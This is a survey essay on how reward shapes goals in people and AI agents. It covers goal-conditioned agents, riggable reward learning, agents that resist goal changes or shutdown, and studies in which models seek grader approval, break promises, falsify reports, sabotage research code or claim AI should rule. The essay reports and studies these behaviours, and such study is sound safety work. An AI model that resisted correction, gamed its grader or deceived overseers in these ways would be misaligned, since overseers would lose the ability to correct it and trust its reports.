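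Steven Byrnes gives a broader account of where human desires come from. In his view, largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem compute reward using dozens of rules, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Other parts of the brain, including the cortex, learn about the world and acquire desires during a person's life. When something turns out better than predicted, the brain raises the value of whatever thoughts became active about half a second earlier. People therefore come to want particular things that no innate rule specifies, as in Turner's pizza example.

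On Byrnes's account, whether a person is a reward maximiser depends on which parts of the brain one counts. The part that makes plans tries to maximise whatever the person currently values, such as evenings out with friends. A separate process keeps adjusting those values to fit the rewards the person receives. Byrnes describes the two together as a reward-maximising learner. Byrnes thinks some people are hedonists because they also come to value reward itself.

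In 2021 Byrnes replied to *Reward is Enough* by arguing that a single reward could not sensibly train the whole brain. One of his examples is a young songbird. The part of its brain that controls its voice should get more reward when the song is better. Another part decides whether the bird practises or looks for food, and it should get more reward for practising when the song is worse, because practice is most useful then. A single signal can't do both jobs, and Byrnes says that evolution gave birds two.

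Another example is a man on a camping trip who wakes to a scuttling sound and sees a huge spider running towards him. If the shock changed his entire brain to make such shocks less likely, he might learn to close his tent, but he might equally learn not to hear scuttling, or to mistake spiders for something harmless. Perception therefore has to learn from whether its predictions come true, not from whether the news is pleasant. Byrnes would apply the same principle to AI. If a system has a strong goal of inventing a better solar panel, the part that chooses what to say to people should learn from a separate reward for honesty, so that it doesn't learn to manipulate them in pursuit of that goal.

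A reader objected that a bird with a large enough brain and enough time could discover that bad singing now leads to good singing later. On this view, separate rewards are a shortcut evolution took that an artificial learner might not need. Byrnes allowed that some reward signal could probably produce any motivation in principle, but doubted that designers could calculate it in practice. Silver and colleagues also let their agents learn by prediction, so both sides accept that a capable learner needs more than a stream of rewards. They still disagree about whether everything else the learner needs can serve a single reward.

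Like Alexander, Byrnes distinguishes what evolution achieved from what one brain or machine can learn from its own rewards, and he complains that *Reward is Enough* conflates the two.

### Approval as a reward

In his later work, Byrnes argues that one innate reward has an outsized influence on human goals. Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If she seems pleased, your brain produces a reward, and if she seems annoyed, it produces a penalty. The response then extends to times when Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes calls this approval reward and thinks it may occur thousands of times a day. It would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

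It would also explain how people pursue distant goals. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor has never been one, so past rewards for practising medicine can't be motivating her. Byrnes thinks she enjoys today's chemistry class partly because she imagines what people she admires would think of her. Similarly, someone saving for a car gives something up now but also feels proud now.

Approval may also explain why people, unlike Bensinger's werewolf, are often relaxed about their goals changing. A paperclip maximiser judges any change by its present goal, but according to Byrnes, what people want to want comes mostly from what their friends and heroes would admire. If those friends and heroes admire someone who grows out of old ambitions, a person will welcome that kind of change.

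The theory is appealing but still speculative, and the brain circuit Byrnes proposes is hypothetical. One reader complained that if approval reward can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that other theories don't. Another suggested that asking "what would my community approve of?" is just a sensible shortcut in a complicated world, which people could learn without an innate reward for it. A good test would be whether people who respond weakly to approval are also less willing to see their goals change.

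Byrnes thinks sociopaths are people in whom approval reward and a related reward for other people's happiness are very weak. Some of them are highly competent. If he is right, approval reward may explain much of what is distinctive about human goals without being necessary for human-level intelligence.

### Goals people set for themselves

People also climb mountains, finish crosswords and train for races, often with no reward except having done it. Juechems and Summerfield start from what they call the reward paradox. Animals don't receive points from their environment as players do from a video game. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the brain has to assign it a value. The same hamburger may have a high value for a hungry person, a low value for someone nervous about an exam and a negative value for a vegetarian.

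They propose that people create new set points during their lives, for things like professional status, savings or moral worth, and that reward is progress towards them. A student might decide to become a lawyer without comparing every possible future to find the most rewarding one. An hour of study is then rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. If her distance from the goal falls from 10 to 9, the reward is 1. If she had chosen to become a musician, the same hour might have brought no reward.

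An experiment by Juechems and colleagues gives the idea some support. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and earned money according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned them two units. On each turn they chose between offers of different numbers of each animal. They gave about as much weight to which animal they were short of as to which offer was larger, and activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But participants were paid to keep the two numbers close, so the experiment shows that people can follow such a goal and provides little evidence about how they come to adopt one.

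Some recent cognitive science research describes such goals as short programs that produce reward. A child might decide to throw socks into a laundry basket from behind a table, scoring one point for each sock that lands in it and starting again after three misses. The child has written a reward function, and may practise hard for an hour to score well on it. The next day the child might throw from farther away or invent another game. Reward has shaped this child's goals, but the child is also deciding what counts as reward.

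It is less clear what makes one invented goal worth adopting over another. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that their account risks being circular, because if rewards come from getting closer to goals, people can't choose their goals for the reward without some earlier source of value. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to a hierarchy of more complicated goals, so that hunger leads to a wish for money, which leads to a wish for a law degree. They also suggest that social influence and a good deal of arbitrariness play a part, but say they don't know how people's goals are computed.

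The strengthened second premise of the central argument depends on which of these is right. If every new goal is a means of satisfying innate needs, then people have something like a fixed target, and the child's game is one more way of escaping boredom or earning approval. But people can revise their top-level goals if they can adopt a goal that serves no earlier goal or need, and keep it when it conflicts with their needs. A hunger striker looks like an example, but Byrnes could answer that imagined approval outweighs the hunger. Nobody has yet found a way to measure all the rewards independently of what the person does.

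### Are people reward maximisers?

People and rats are partly reward maximisers in one sense, since reward trains much of what they do. It is much less likely that human behaviour earns the most reward possible. The rats that kept pulling a chain for sugar they no longer liked were not maximising reward in this sense, and neither are people who stay in jobs out of habit. People do sometimes plan for reward, as when someone skips lunch to enjoy a big dinner. A smaller number may value the reward signal itself above most other things. None of this requires a single reward to govern the whole mind, and Byrnes's examples of the songbird and the spider are good reasons to think that no single reward does so in animals.

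Changing rewards are also too common to explain human intelligence. Rats and fruit flies change what they pursue when their bodies need something else, yet neither has human-level intelligence. The ability to invent entirely new goals may be closer to what sets people apart. But people evolved with bodies to keep alive and neighbours to please, and a machine doesn't need to have either. Experiments on people and rats can show that a mind with many changing rewards can reach human-level intelligence, but not whether a machine with one unchanging reward could too, because no animal has only one unchanging reward.

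## Machines whose goals can be changed, and whether they would resist

Engineers have options that evolution didn't. They could give a machine the same reward for its whole life, or build a machine that takes a new goal from its owner every morning and is never hungry or in want of anyone's approval. The second machine would need abilities that work for many different goals, and it would have to let its owner keep changing its goal.

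People do something similar at work. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (John Wentworth, 2022) lists the jobs one colleague had to do over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. The colleague did most of them only once, and did them reasonably well.

### Agents that take the goal as an input

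A simple way to make a goal changeable is to give it to the policy along with the observation:

π(action | situation, goal)

Suppose the bin robot receives, with each camera image, a code for the place where an item should go. During training, the code changes between attempts, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if the item ends up in the place the code specifies. The network learns to grip cans and cross rooms whatever the code is. After training, the owner can change the robot's goal by sending a different code, without retraining the network.

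Researchers call such agents goal-conditioned. They can also learn from failures. If the code meant "crate" and the robot left the can on the shelf, the learning algorithm can relabel the attempt as a successful delivery to the shelf. Language models are similar in that the same network will translate a letter or correct a program depending on the prompt.

The robot may still fail with a code unlike any in its training. Training also always rewarded it for the same thing, putting the item where the code said. If the robot came to want exactly that, it would have a fixed desire to obey the code, and it might prefer to send itself an easy code.

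Wentworth describes a more flexible arrangement, general-purpose search, which takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. Route-finding is a familiar example. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and has to reach the garden shed. The hall is 6 metres away and 10 metres from the shed in a straight line, a total of 16. The patio is 9 metres away and 4 metres from the shed, a total of 13, so A*, a standard route-finding method, explores the patio first. If the owner chooses the front gate instead, which is 3 metres from the hall and 12 from the patio, the totals become 9 and 21, and the same program explores the hall first.

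The straight-line distance is a heuristic, a rough estimate that guides the search. The program calculates it by ignoring the walls, which makes the problem easy. Wentworth points out that such heuristics depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, someone with a full diary can plan a shopping trip by finding a free hour first and then choosing a shop, and the same method works for a film or a workout.

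Wentworth expects training to produce this kind of search. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so it helps if the search can call itself with a smaller goal. One reusable search also takes up less of a network than a separate method for every problem, and Wentworth thinks training favours compact solutions. A commenter, Ivan Vendrov, doubted that training favours compactness. If it did, he argued, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth of its size or less, but in practice they can shrink it only to about half before performance drops sharply. The rest of the argument still made him think such searches were more likely than he had before.

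Changing a machine's goal may also make it somewhat less capable. A chess program is very good at evaluating which positions lead to a win. If its owner changed the goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the program could search for moves that did so, but much of what it had learned would no longer help, and it would need to learn new heuristics.

### Looking for the goal inside a trained agent

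If a trained network contained a search of this kind, its makers might be able to find where the search takes its goal from and put in a different one. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to do this with a small agent of about 5 million parameters. The agent had trained for a billion steps, using a model-free method, on Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

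The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple detectors, to identify from the network's internal activity which of several intermediate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations, because its surroundings and inventory usually made the best next step obvious. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes had learned didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

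Changing the network's weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then moved only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for it to match the retrained copy at the new task. Other transplants made it craft torches or build bridges across water.

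*Searching for Goals* interprets these results as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals, rather like shards. The researchers could strengthen the reflexes for hunting cows, but they found no long-range planning that they could direct toward a goal of their choice. They also had to retrain the agent to find out which weights to change, so their method didn't save them any retraining.

This is one small agent, and it may have needed only reflexes. *Searching for Goals* cites a maze-solving agent whose behaviour did change when researchers altered its internal representation of a goal. It also cites a model-free agent that had learned to plan many steps ahead, but its environment offered no other goal to redirect it towards. Language models may be easier to redirect than any of these agents, because their training text covers almost everything their makers might want them to pursue.

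### Why complicated goals have to be learned

Designers could try to avoid this search by writing a goal into the machine themselves. Beren Millidge, who also worked on reward bases, argues that this is impractical for complicated goals in a complicated world. An agent that plans has to compare possible futures, so it needs a function that can score any situation it might imagine.

Suppose the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If the function scores what the agent sees, the agent scores well by staring at paperclips and loses points whenever it looks away to make more. A new camera might make the function useless. If the function scores the agent's internal model of the world, the agent can count paperclips that are out of sight. But its designers have to know how it will represent paperclips. Their function may also stop making sense when the agent replaces its early ideas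 about matter with better ones.

Chess and Go avoid the problem because their rules define what a position is and what counts as winning. Millidge concludes that for most other goals, the agent will have to learn its scoring function from examples, as a reward model does. People could then correct the function by supplying better examples. But the function might drift as the agent gained experience, and a planner would tend to choose futures that the function scored too highly.

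Millidge concedes that this argument isn't a proof. The argument also applies much less to a desire for reward than to a desire for paperclips. An agent that wanted its counter to rise would have to learn what makes the counter rise, but nobody would have to define paperclips or human welfare for it. A learned goal can also still become fixed, since the designers could switch off the learning.

### Letting users choose the reward

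Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) proposes a learned reward that user feedback can change. They still think one simple reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but they accept that users also need to be able to steer an agent. In their plan, a neural network calculates the reward from real-world signals such as costs, sales or exam results, and the user's satisfaction adjusts how the network selects and combines those signals. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, the reward could depend on the user's exam results.

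Suppose a demanding timetable raises the user's exam score by 8 points a month but reduces their sleep by 6 hours, while a gentler one raises the score by 5 points and reduces their sleep by 1 hour. An agent rewarded only for exam points picks the demanding timetable. If the user complains and the network starts to deduct a point for each lost hour, the rewards become 2 for the demanding timetable and 4 for the gentler one, so the agent switches. The weights change much as they do in reward bases, but in response to the user's feedback instead of bodily needs.

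Silver suggested on a podcast that this could also stop an agent from covering the world in paperclips, because it would notice that people were distressed and choose a different combination of signals. He added that much research remained to be done.

Steven Byrnes quotes and rejects the plan in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), although he agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of agents like these. He argues that a good enough planner could find a terrible way to maximise any of the signals. The Spanish tutor could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. It could also make copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case money helped it teach Spanish. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward would give it a reason to force the user to express satisfaction. Byrnes compares the options to a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues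 that a clever method of choosing between combinations of signals doesn't help if they all lead somewhere bad.

At present, developers who dislike what an agent does can turn it off, edit the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and then fail suddenly, because a sufficiently capable agent will plan around being turned off, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch.

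Byrnes had to guess at some of the details because the proposal is only a few paragraphs long. His objection is strongest against an agent that plans far ahead for whatever the reward function measures. An agent rewarded only for the next hour would have little reason to steal money, but it would also lose the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want. An agent might instead learn desires that differ from its reward. Byrnes accepts that these could turn out harmless, but sees no reason to count on it. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody has found it yet.

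### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Feedback can mislead an agent even if the agent doesn't manipulate anyone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If her AI assistant wrongly concludes that she likes them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

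The main example has three situations, which we can picture as stages in a delivery robot's work. The robot waits 100 minutes on average for a parcel, carries it for one minute and spends another minute handing it over. Its owner values waiting at 0, carrying at −1 because it drains the battery, and a delivery at 100. A robot that delivers every parcel earns an average of 99 points every 102 minutes, or about 0.97 a minute.

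The owner is pleased to see the robot carrying a parcel, because a delivery usually follows. Suppose the reward function learns from this to give 5 points for each minute of carrying. Delivering parcels now earns 105 points in 102 minutes, or about 1.03 a minute, while holding one parcel forever earns 5 a minute, so the robot never delivers it. By the owner's real standard, the robot earns −1 a minute, the worst possible result.

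Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They also show how the confusion can arise. People choosing between two short clips of behaviour consider what is likely to happen next. A common method of learning from such choices assumes that they don't, so it can treat the value of a situation (its expected future reward) as the reward itself.

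The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-situation example, but something similar has happened in a video game. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing. It earns reward whenever a patient resists the urge for a minute and none once the patient has recovered and left, so it might keep asking for one-minute efforts and never move on to longer ones. The company would probably correct this, but the therapist might then get stuck on some other intermediate step.

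Silver and Sutton's plan is open to the same mistake, because users are often satisfied by signs of progress. It could even affect attempts to turn an agent off. If people rewarded an agent for each step towards shutting down, it could get more reward by continuing to take these steps without ever finishing.

### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Even if the makers avoid these mistakes and know exactly which goal they want to install, the agent may have a reason to stop them. In their 2016 work on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that resemble those in the grid world of rocks and diamonds but can rewrite their own goals. A hedonistic agent scores each future day by the goal it will have on that day. A realistic agent scores future days by its present goal and foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour. An ignorant agent also uses its present goal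 but does not foresee this change.

Suppose the bin robot's current goal gives it 1 point for each item in the bin, and it bins 10 a day. It could install a new goal that gives 100 points every day whatever happens. Under the new goal it would have no reason to bin anything, so we can assume it would stop.

| Agent | Value of keeping the present goal | Value of installing the new goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
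| Hedonistic | 10 a day | 100 a day | Installs it |
| Realistic | 10 a day | 0 a day | Refuses |
| Ignorant | 10 a day | 10 a day | Indifferent |

The ignorant robot wrongly expects to keep binning 10 items a day under the new goal. Because it expects no loss, it might install the new goal by accident.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess player that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that always gives the highest score. It then has no reason to play well, and may only need to prevent anyone from changing the goal back. A realistic chess player would not type the command, because it predicts that its future self would then accept any move and lose games.

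A realistic agent provably makes only those changes to itself that leave its choices as good as before, judged by its original goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. For example, a realistic chess player might still tamper with the chess program so that it reported wins.

None of these robots is quite what the makers would want. If the makers decide to reward sorting instead, the hedonistic robot cooperates only if it expects a higher score, and the realistic robot objects if sorting means binning fewer items. The ignorant robot doesn't object, but for the same reason it does nothing to avoid damaging itself.

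A realistic agent can have a reason to stop learning what its makers want. If each lesson replaces its goal with a slightly different one, stopping the lessons would serve its current goal better. Current language models don't explicitly calculate how well each option would serve their goals, but some have acted to protect their values when they believed that training would change them.

### Steering what the agent learns to want

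The makers could instead give the agent one lasting goal of finding out what they want and doing it. Learning what they want would then serve the agent's present goal. But the agent might still be able to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue.

If the parent says "banker", the child will earn 10 points by becoming a banker. If the parent says "doctor", the child will earn 1 point by becoming a doctor, which is harder. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother, because even if it loses 1 point by asking her, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. It gives up a point to hear an answer it already knew, which is a waste whether it is judged by the reward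 for becoming a banker or the reward for becoming a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if an agent can push it, on average, towards the reward function it prefers. They would like the process to be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is one of the worlds it might be in. The agent's actions can help it learn which world it is in but can't change which reward function is right in that world. If the parents are known to agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

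An agent can have a reason to interfere with its reward even when it can't change the average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for white's victory is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

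Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move cost 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent had learned this from experience. If it asked a parent which career to pursue, only the stethoscope would be rewarded, with 1. If it didn't ask, its reward function remained an even mixture of the two careers, and going straight to the money gave ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it learned not to ask. Under the reward function for becoming a doctor, it received −0.1, when it could have received 0.9.

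Their remedy is to define the agent's goal by what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. For example, the agent's goal could be to maximise the reward that its makers would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the makers would have written.

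This works only if the makers can carefully define the whole arrangement in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while the agent is running "will almost certainly be riggable". That is a serious problem for the Spanish tutor, because the user's continuing feedback is what makes its goal easy to change.

### Reshaping desires too little or too much

The makers also have to decide how long to keep reshaping an agent's desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines an AI that, like the brain in his account, keeps adjusting its desires to fit its rewards. If this continues long enough, the desires come to fit the reward function's mistakes too. The tutor might start out wanting its student to speak Spanish and end up wanting high marks by any means.

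Stopping early also has dangers. The AI's desires would then depend partly on what it happened to experience first, and it would have to apply them to situations that nobody had foreseen. If the makers fixed "human flourishing" as its strongest desire, a new technology might then provide some of what people mean by those words while destroying the rest. A person would think about the case and notice how they felt, but the AI would have only its old concept, and might reach a strange answer or none at all. One reader replied that language models already reason sensibly about unusual moral cases. Byrnes thinks that human writing, including a great deal of science fiction, covers many such cases, and that a truly new situation would be harder.

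The AI might also stop the adjustment itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to learn to want cigarettes, and an AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. It could also edit its own learning program, which is much easier than brain surgery. Byrnes considers such resistance a very strong default for an AI that cares about the distant future, but not inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires as a sign of growing wiser.

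Goals can also change without anyone intending it. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between changes in what an agent values and changes in how it understands the world. Learning to like mushrooms is a change in values. A person who decides that cows are pets, and starts to protect them, may just be applying the values they already had to cows.

People often come to value a means for its own sake, as when someone who needed money for other things begins to enjoy getting rich. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a fault in a reward function, but Herd and colleagues point out that it can make a person's values more stable. A Christian who helps the poor in obedience to God may come to value helping in itself, and so still want to help after losing their faith. If their only goal had been to obey God, they would have lost that goal along with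 their faith.

Designers could prevent new values from forming by building in a fixed goal, but the agent's behaviour would depend heavily on how it understood that one goal. If they let new values form by association, as they do in people, the agent would be less vulnerable to a single change of belief, but it might become attached to the wrong things. An agent that valued rabbits, for example, might be satisfied with simulated ones, which are easier to look after. Herd and colleagues conclude that each remedy makes some other kind of change more likely.

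### Changeable goals and the central argument

This supports the third premise of the central argument, that what reward points to can change. An agent that faces new problems benefits from abilities it can apply to new goals, so general intelligence tends to go with goals that can be changed. But such an agent may still have a fixed target, like the freelancer who cared only about money.

An agent may also be easy to change at first and hard to change later. Until it understands what retraining does, it has no reason to resist. Once it can foresee the effects and judges them by its present goal, it usually has a reason to protect that goal. Bensinger's argument about the werewolf suggests that its goals could then become permanent. It wouldn't lose any abilities in the process. The realistic robot that refuses the new goal can be as good at planning as the hedonistic one that installs it.

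## What trained AI systems pursue

Whether a real AI would protect its goals depends partly on what those goals are. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists the main possibilities. It considers Agent-3, an imagined AI that does research for the company that made it. The company has written instructions for how Agent-3 should behave, but automated graders score most of its work, and training strengthens whatever scores well.

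### The rival predictions

Kokotajlo considers several goals that Agent-3 might come to have. It might follow its written instructions, or do what its developers meant even where the instructions are badly worded. It might want reward, or something that usually went with reward during training, such as knowledge or resources. Its goals might also come from the human writing used in pre-training. Kokotajlo says he is extremely uncertain which prediction is right.

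A model might also learn to follow its instructions only in part. If a company trains a model to be both helpful and harmless, the model would probably keep following an instruction never to threaten users, because doing so doesn't lower its score. But refusing to work on a scheme that looks unethical could lower its helpfulness score, so training might make the model less likely to refuse. Similarly, a model told to be honest could learn whatever kind of honesty scores best.

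The main argument that Agent-3 will pursue reward is that if it aims at anything else, it will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then change it. This resembles Ruthenis's argument about R. One reply is that if the graders are accurate enough, following the instructions always scores well, so training has nothing to correct. Kokotajlo adds that people and organisations don't really become obsessed with reward, except perhaps for drug addicts. Another prediction is that Agent-3 will pursue correlates of reward, but the goals the developers intended also correlate with reward, so it is unclear why training would favour some other correlate.

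The bin robot can show which observations would tell these predictions apart. Suppose its written rule is to bin anything left on the floor, but its makers mean only rubbish. The counter in the lid adds 1 for anything that drops in, and most of the rubbish in training was crinkly. The makers now switch the counter off, and the robot knows this. They put out a wrapper, a dropped lottery ticket and a crinkly bag of shopping.

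| What the robot pursues | Wrapper on the floor | Lottery ticket on the floor | Crinkly shopping bag on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Bins it | Bins it | Leaves it |
| What its makers meant | Bins it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A rising counter | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Whatever the counter would have rewarded | Bins it | Bins it | Bins it |
| Crinkly things | Bins it | Leaves it | Bins it |

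All five robots would behave identically if the counter were running and there were only wrappers on the floor. Kokotajlo counts both "a rising counter" and "whatever the counter would have rewarded" as versions of the reward hypothesis. An AI pursuing the first would behave differently from one pursuing the second when training has ended, or when the AI can edit the code that scores it.

Mixtures of goals are harder to detect. In what Kokotajlo calls a weighted compromise, an AI balances two goals against each other in every situation. In an "if-else" compromise, it pursues one goal in some situations and another in others. A robot with an if-else compromise might follow the written rule in the kitchen and chase crinkly things in the hall, so its makers would have to repeat the test in many places before they could trust the result.

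In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a test of this kind, using the agent that learned to run to the right in the video game CoinRun. When they moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Its abilities carried over to the new levels, but the intended goal did not. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent was aiming for the end of the level or only had a habit of moving right. The agent had also learned from the game alone, so it is a poor guide to models that have already learned what coins and rewards are.

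### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Moving a coin is easy. Separating a grader's approval from the developers' wishes is harder, because developers build graders to reward what they want.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained models further on invented articles, memos and manuals that presented certain claims as true. Researchers had already found that models trained this way tend to act on such claims much as they act on real knowledge. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did suspect a test, and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

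In one version, the documents described a grader that gives higher marks to code with double quotation marks, and users who prefer single ones. Python, the programming language in these tests, treats both the same way, so neither choice makes a program better. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. The measure compares the two copies:

gap = (share of programs with double marks when the grader wants double and users want single) − (share with double marks when the grader wants single and users want double)

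If the first copy uses double marks in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both use them in 90 per cent, the gap is zero, and the model usually uses double marks regardless of the grader.

A high score alone can't produce this gap. Both copies start with the same abilities and habits and differ only in what they have learned about the grader and the users. A model that picked up good habits from training, but had no interest in its grader, should write much the same code in both cases.

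The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of an invented EU law about coding style. It inferred that the leadership supported the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help users might follow a grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it.

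The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test of the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which on average leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the failure is still a reason to be cautious about small gaps.

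They then tested the four versions of o3 saved from a training run aimed at improving its abilities. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, every pairing of the four parties (grader, users, leadership and EU law), and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever party opposed it. The gaps among the other three parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read about authority. The researchers concluded that neither better memory of the documents nor longer reasoning adequately explained the rise.

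The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on a task involving a promise, but it was smaller on two of the other main sets, where the evidence was mixed.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its work. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, also produced a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

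In that setting, the late version had learned to do what it believed the grader wanted, even when that belief changed. The researchers changed its behaviour by changing its beliefs about the grader's preference, without having to reward it for behaving differently.

These versions had not gone through safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. All four versions came from one training run, and nearly all the tests involved writing code, where reward-seeking is probably strongest. The method doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. An attempt by vigji to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 failed, but Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training history, so both results could be correct.

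### Why training spreads some traits

The o3 experiment measured how a trait changed during training, but it didn't identify the pressures that changed it. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring those pressures. It is meant to identify which features of training make a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, more or less common in a model's responses. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with quantities researchers can measure and compare.

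A simpler equation, from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, illustrates how this kind of selection works. If p is the share of responses that show a behaviour, its log-odds are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each batch of training changes L by roughly

κη × g

Here g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training method. If κη is 0.01 and g stays at 0.5, each batch adds 0.005 to the behaviour's log-odds, and 1,000 batches add 5. A behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of responses then ends up in 60 per cent, while one that starts in 1 in 10,000 reaches only 1.5 per cent. The Beam researchers fitted the constant on a single run. They could then predict whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, using only measurements taken before training on reward began.

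The same arithmetic may explain why van der Weij and colleagues expect more varied training to favour strategies that work across environments. Suppose a trick that works in only one game gains 0.02 in log-odds from each batch on that game, while a general strategy gains 0.005 from each batch on any game. If all 1,000 batches come from one game, the trick gains 20 and the strategy gains 5. If the batches are spread evenly over 100 games, each game's trick gains only 0.2 from its ten batches, while the strategy still gains 5.

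Working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy, since every environment of this sort has a grader. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the number of environments needed for it to prevail by a roughly constant factor.

But reading instructions carefully and checking one's work are general strategies too. Varied training favours all such strategies over narrow tricks, and which one becomes most common depends on how common each is at the start and how much reward it earns. Van der Weij and colleagues report that experiments with several training set-ups supported their framework. Even so, tracking how often a trait appears can't show what a model ultimately pursues. A model might reason about its grader more often because its goal is approval, or because doing so helps it interpret an ambiguous task.

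### Goals that vary with context and training

A small amount of further training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should rule over people. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

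The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. It did not appear when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The affected model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply bad code. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to other questions almost only when the prompt contained that phrase.

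The experiment is good evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on context and that training can quickly overwrite that behaviour. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model that gives a hostile answer to one question in five may not be following any plan. The models also learned by imitating examples, so the experiment doesn't show how training with reward would have affected them.

In a study published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reward in environments that allowed cheating and that the company had used for real training. The model learned to cheat. It also became more likely to cooperate with malicious requests and to sabotage research code, although the training rewarded neither.

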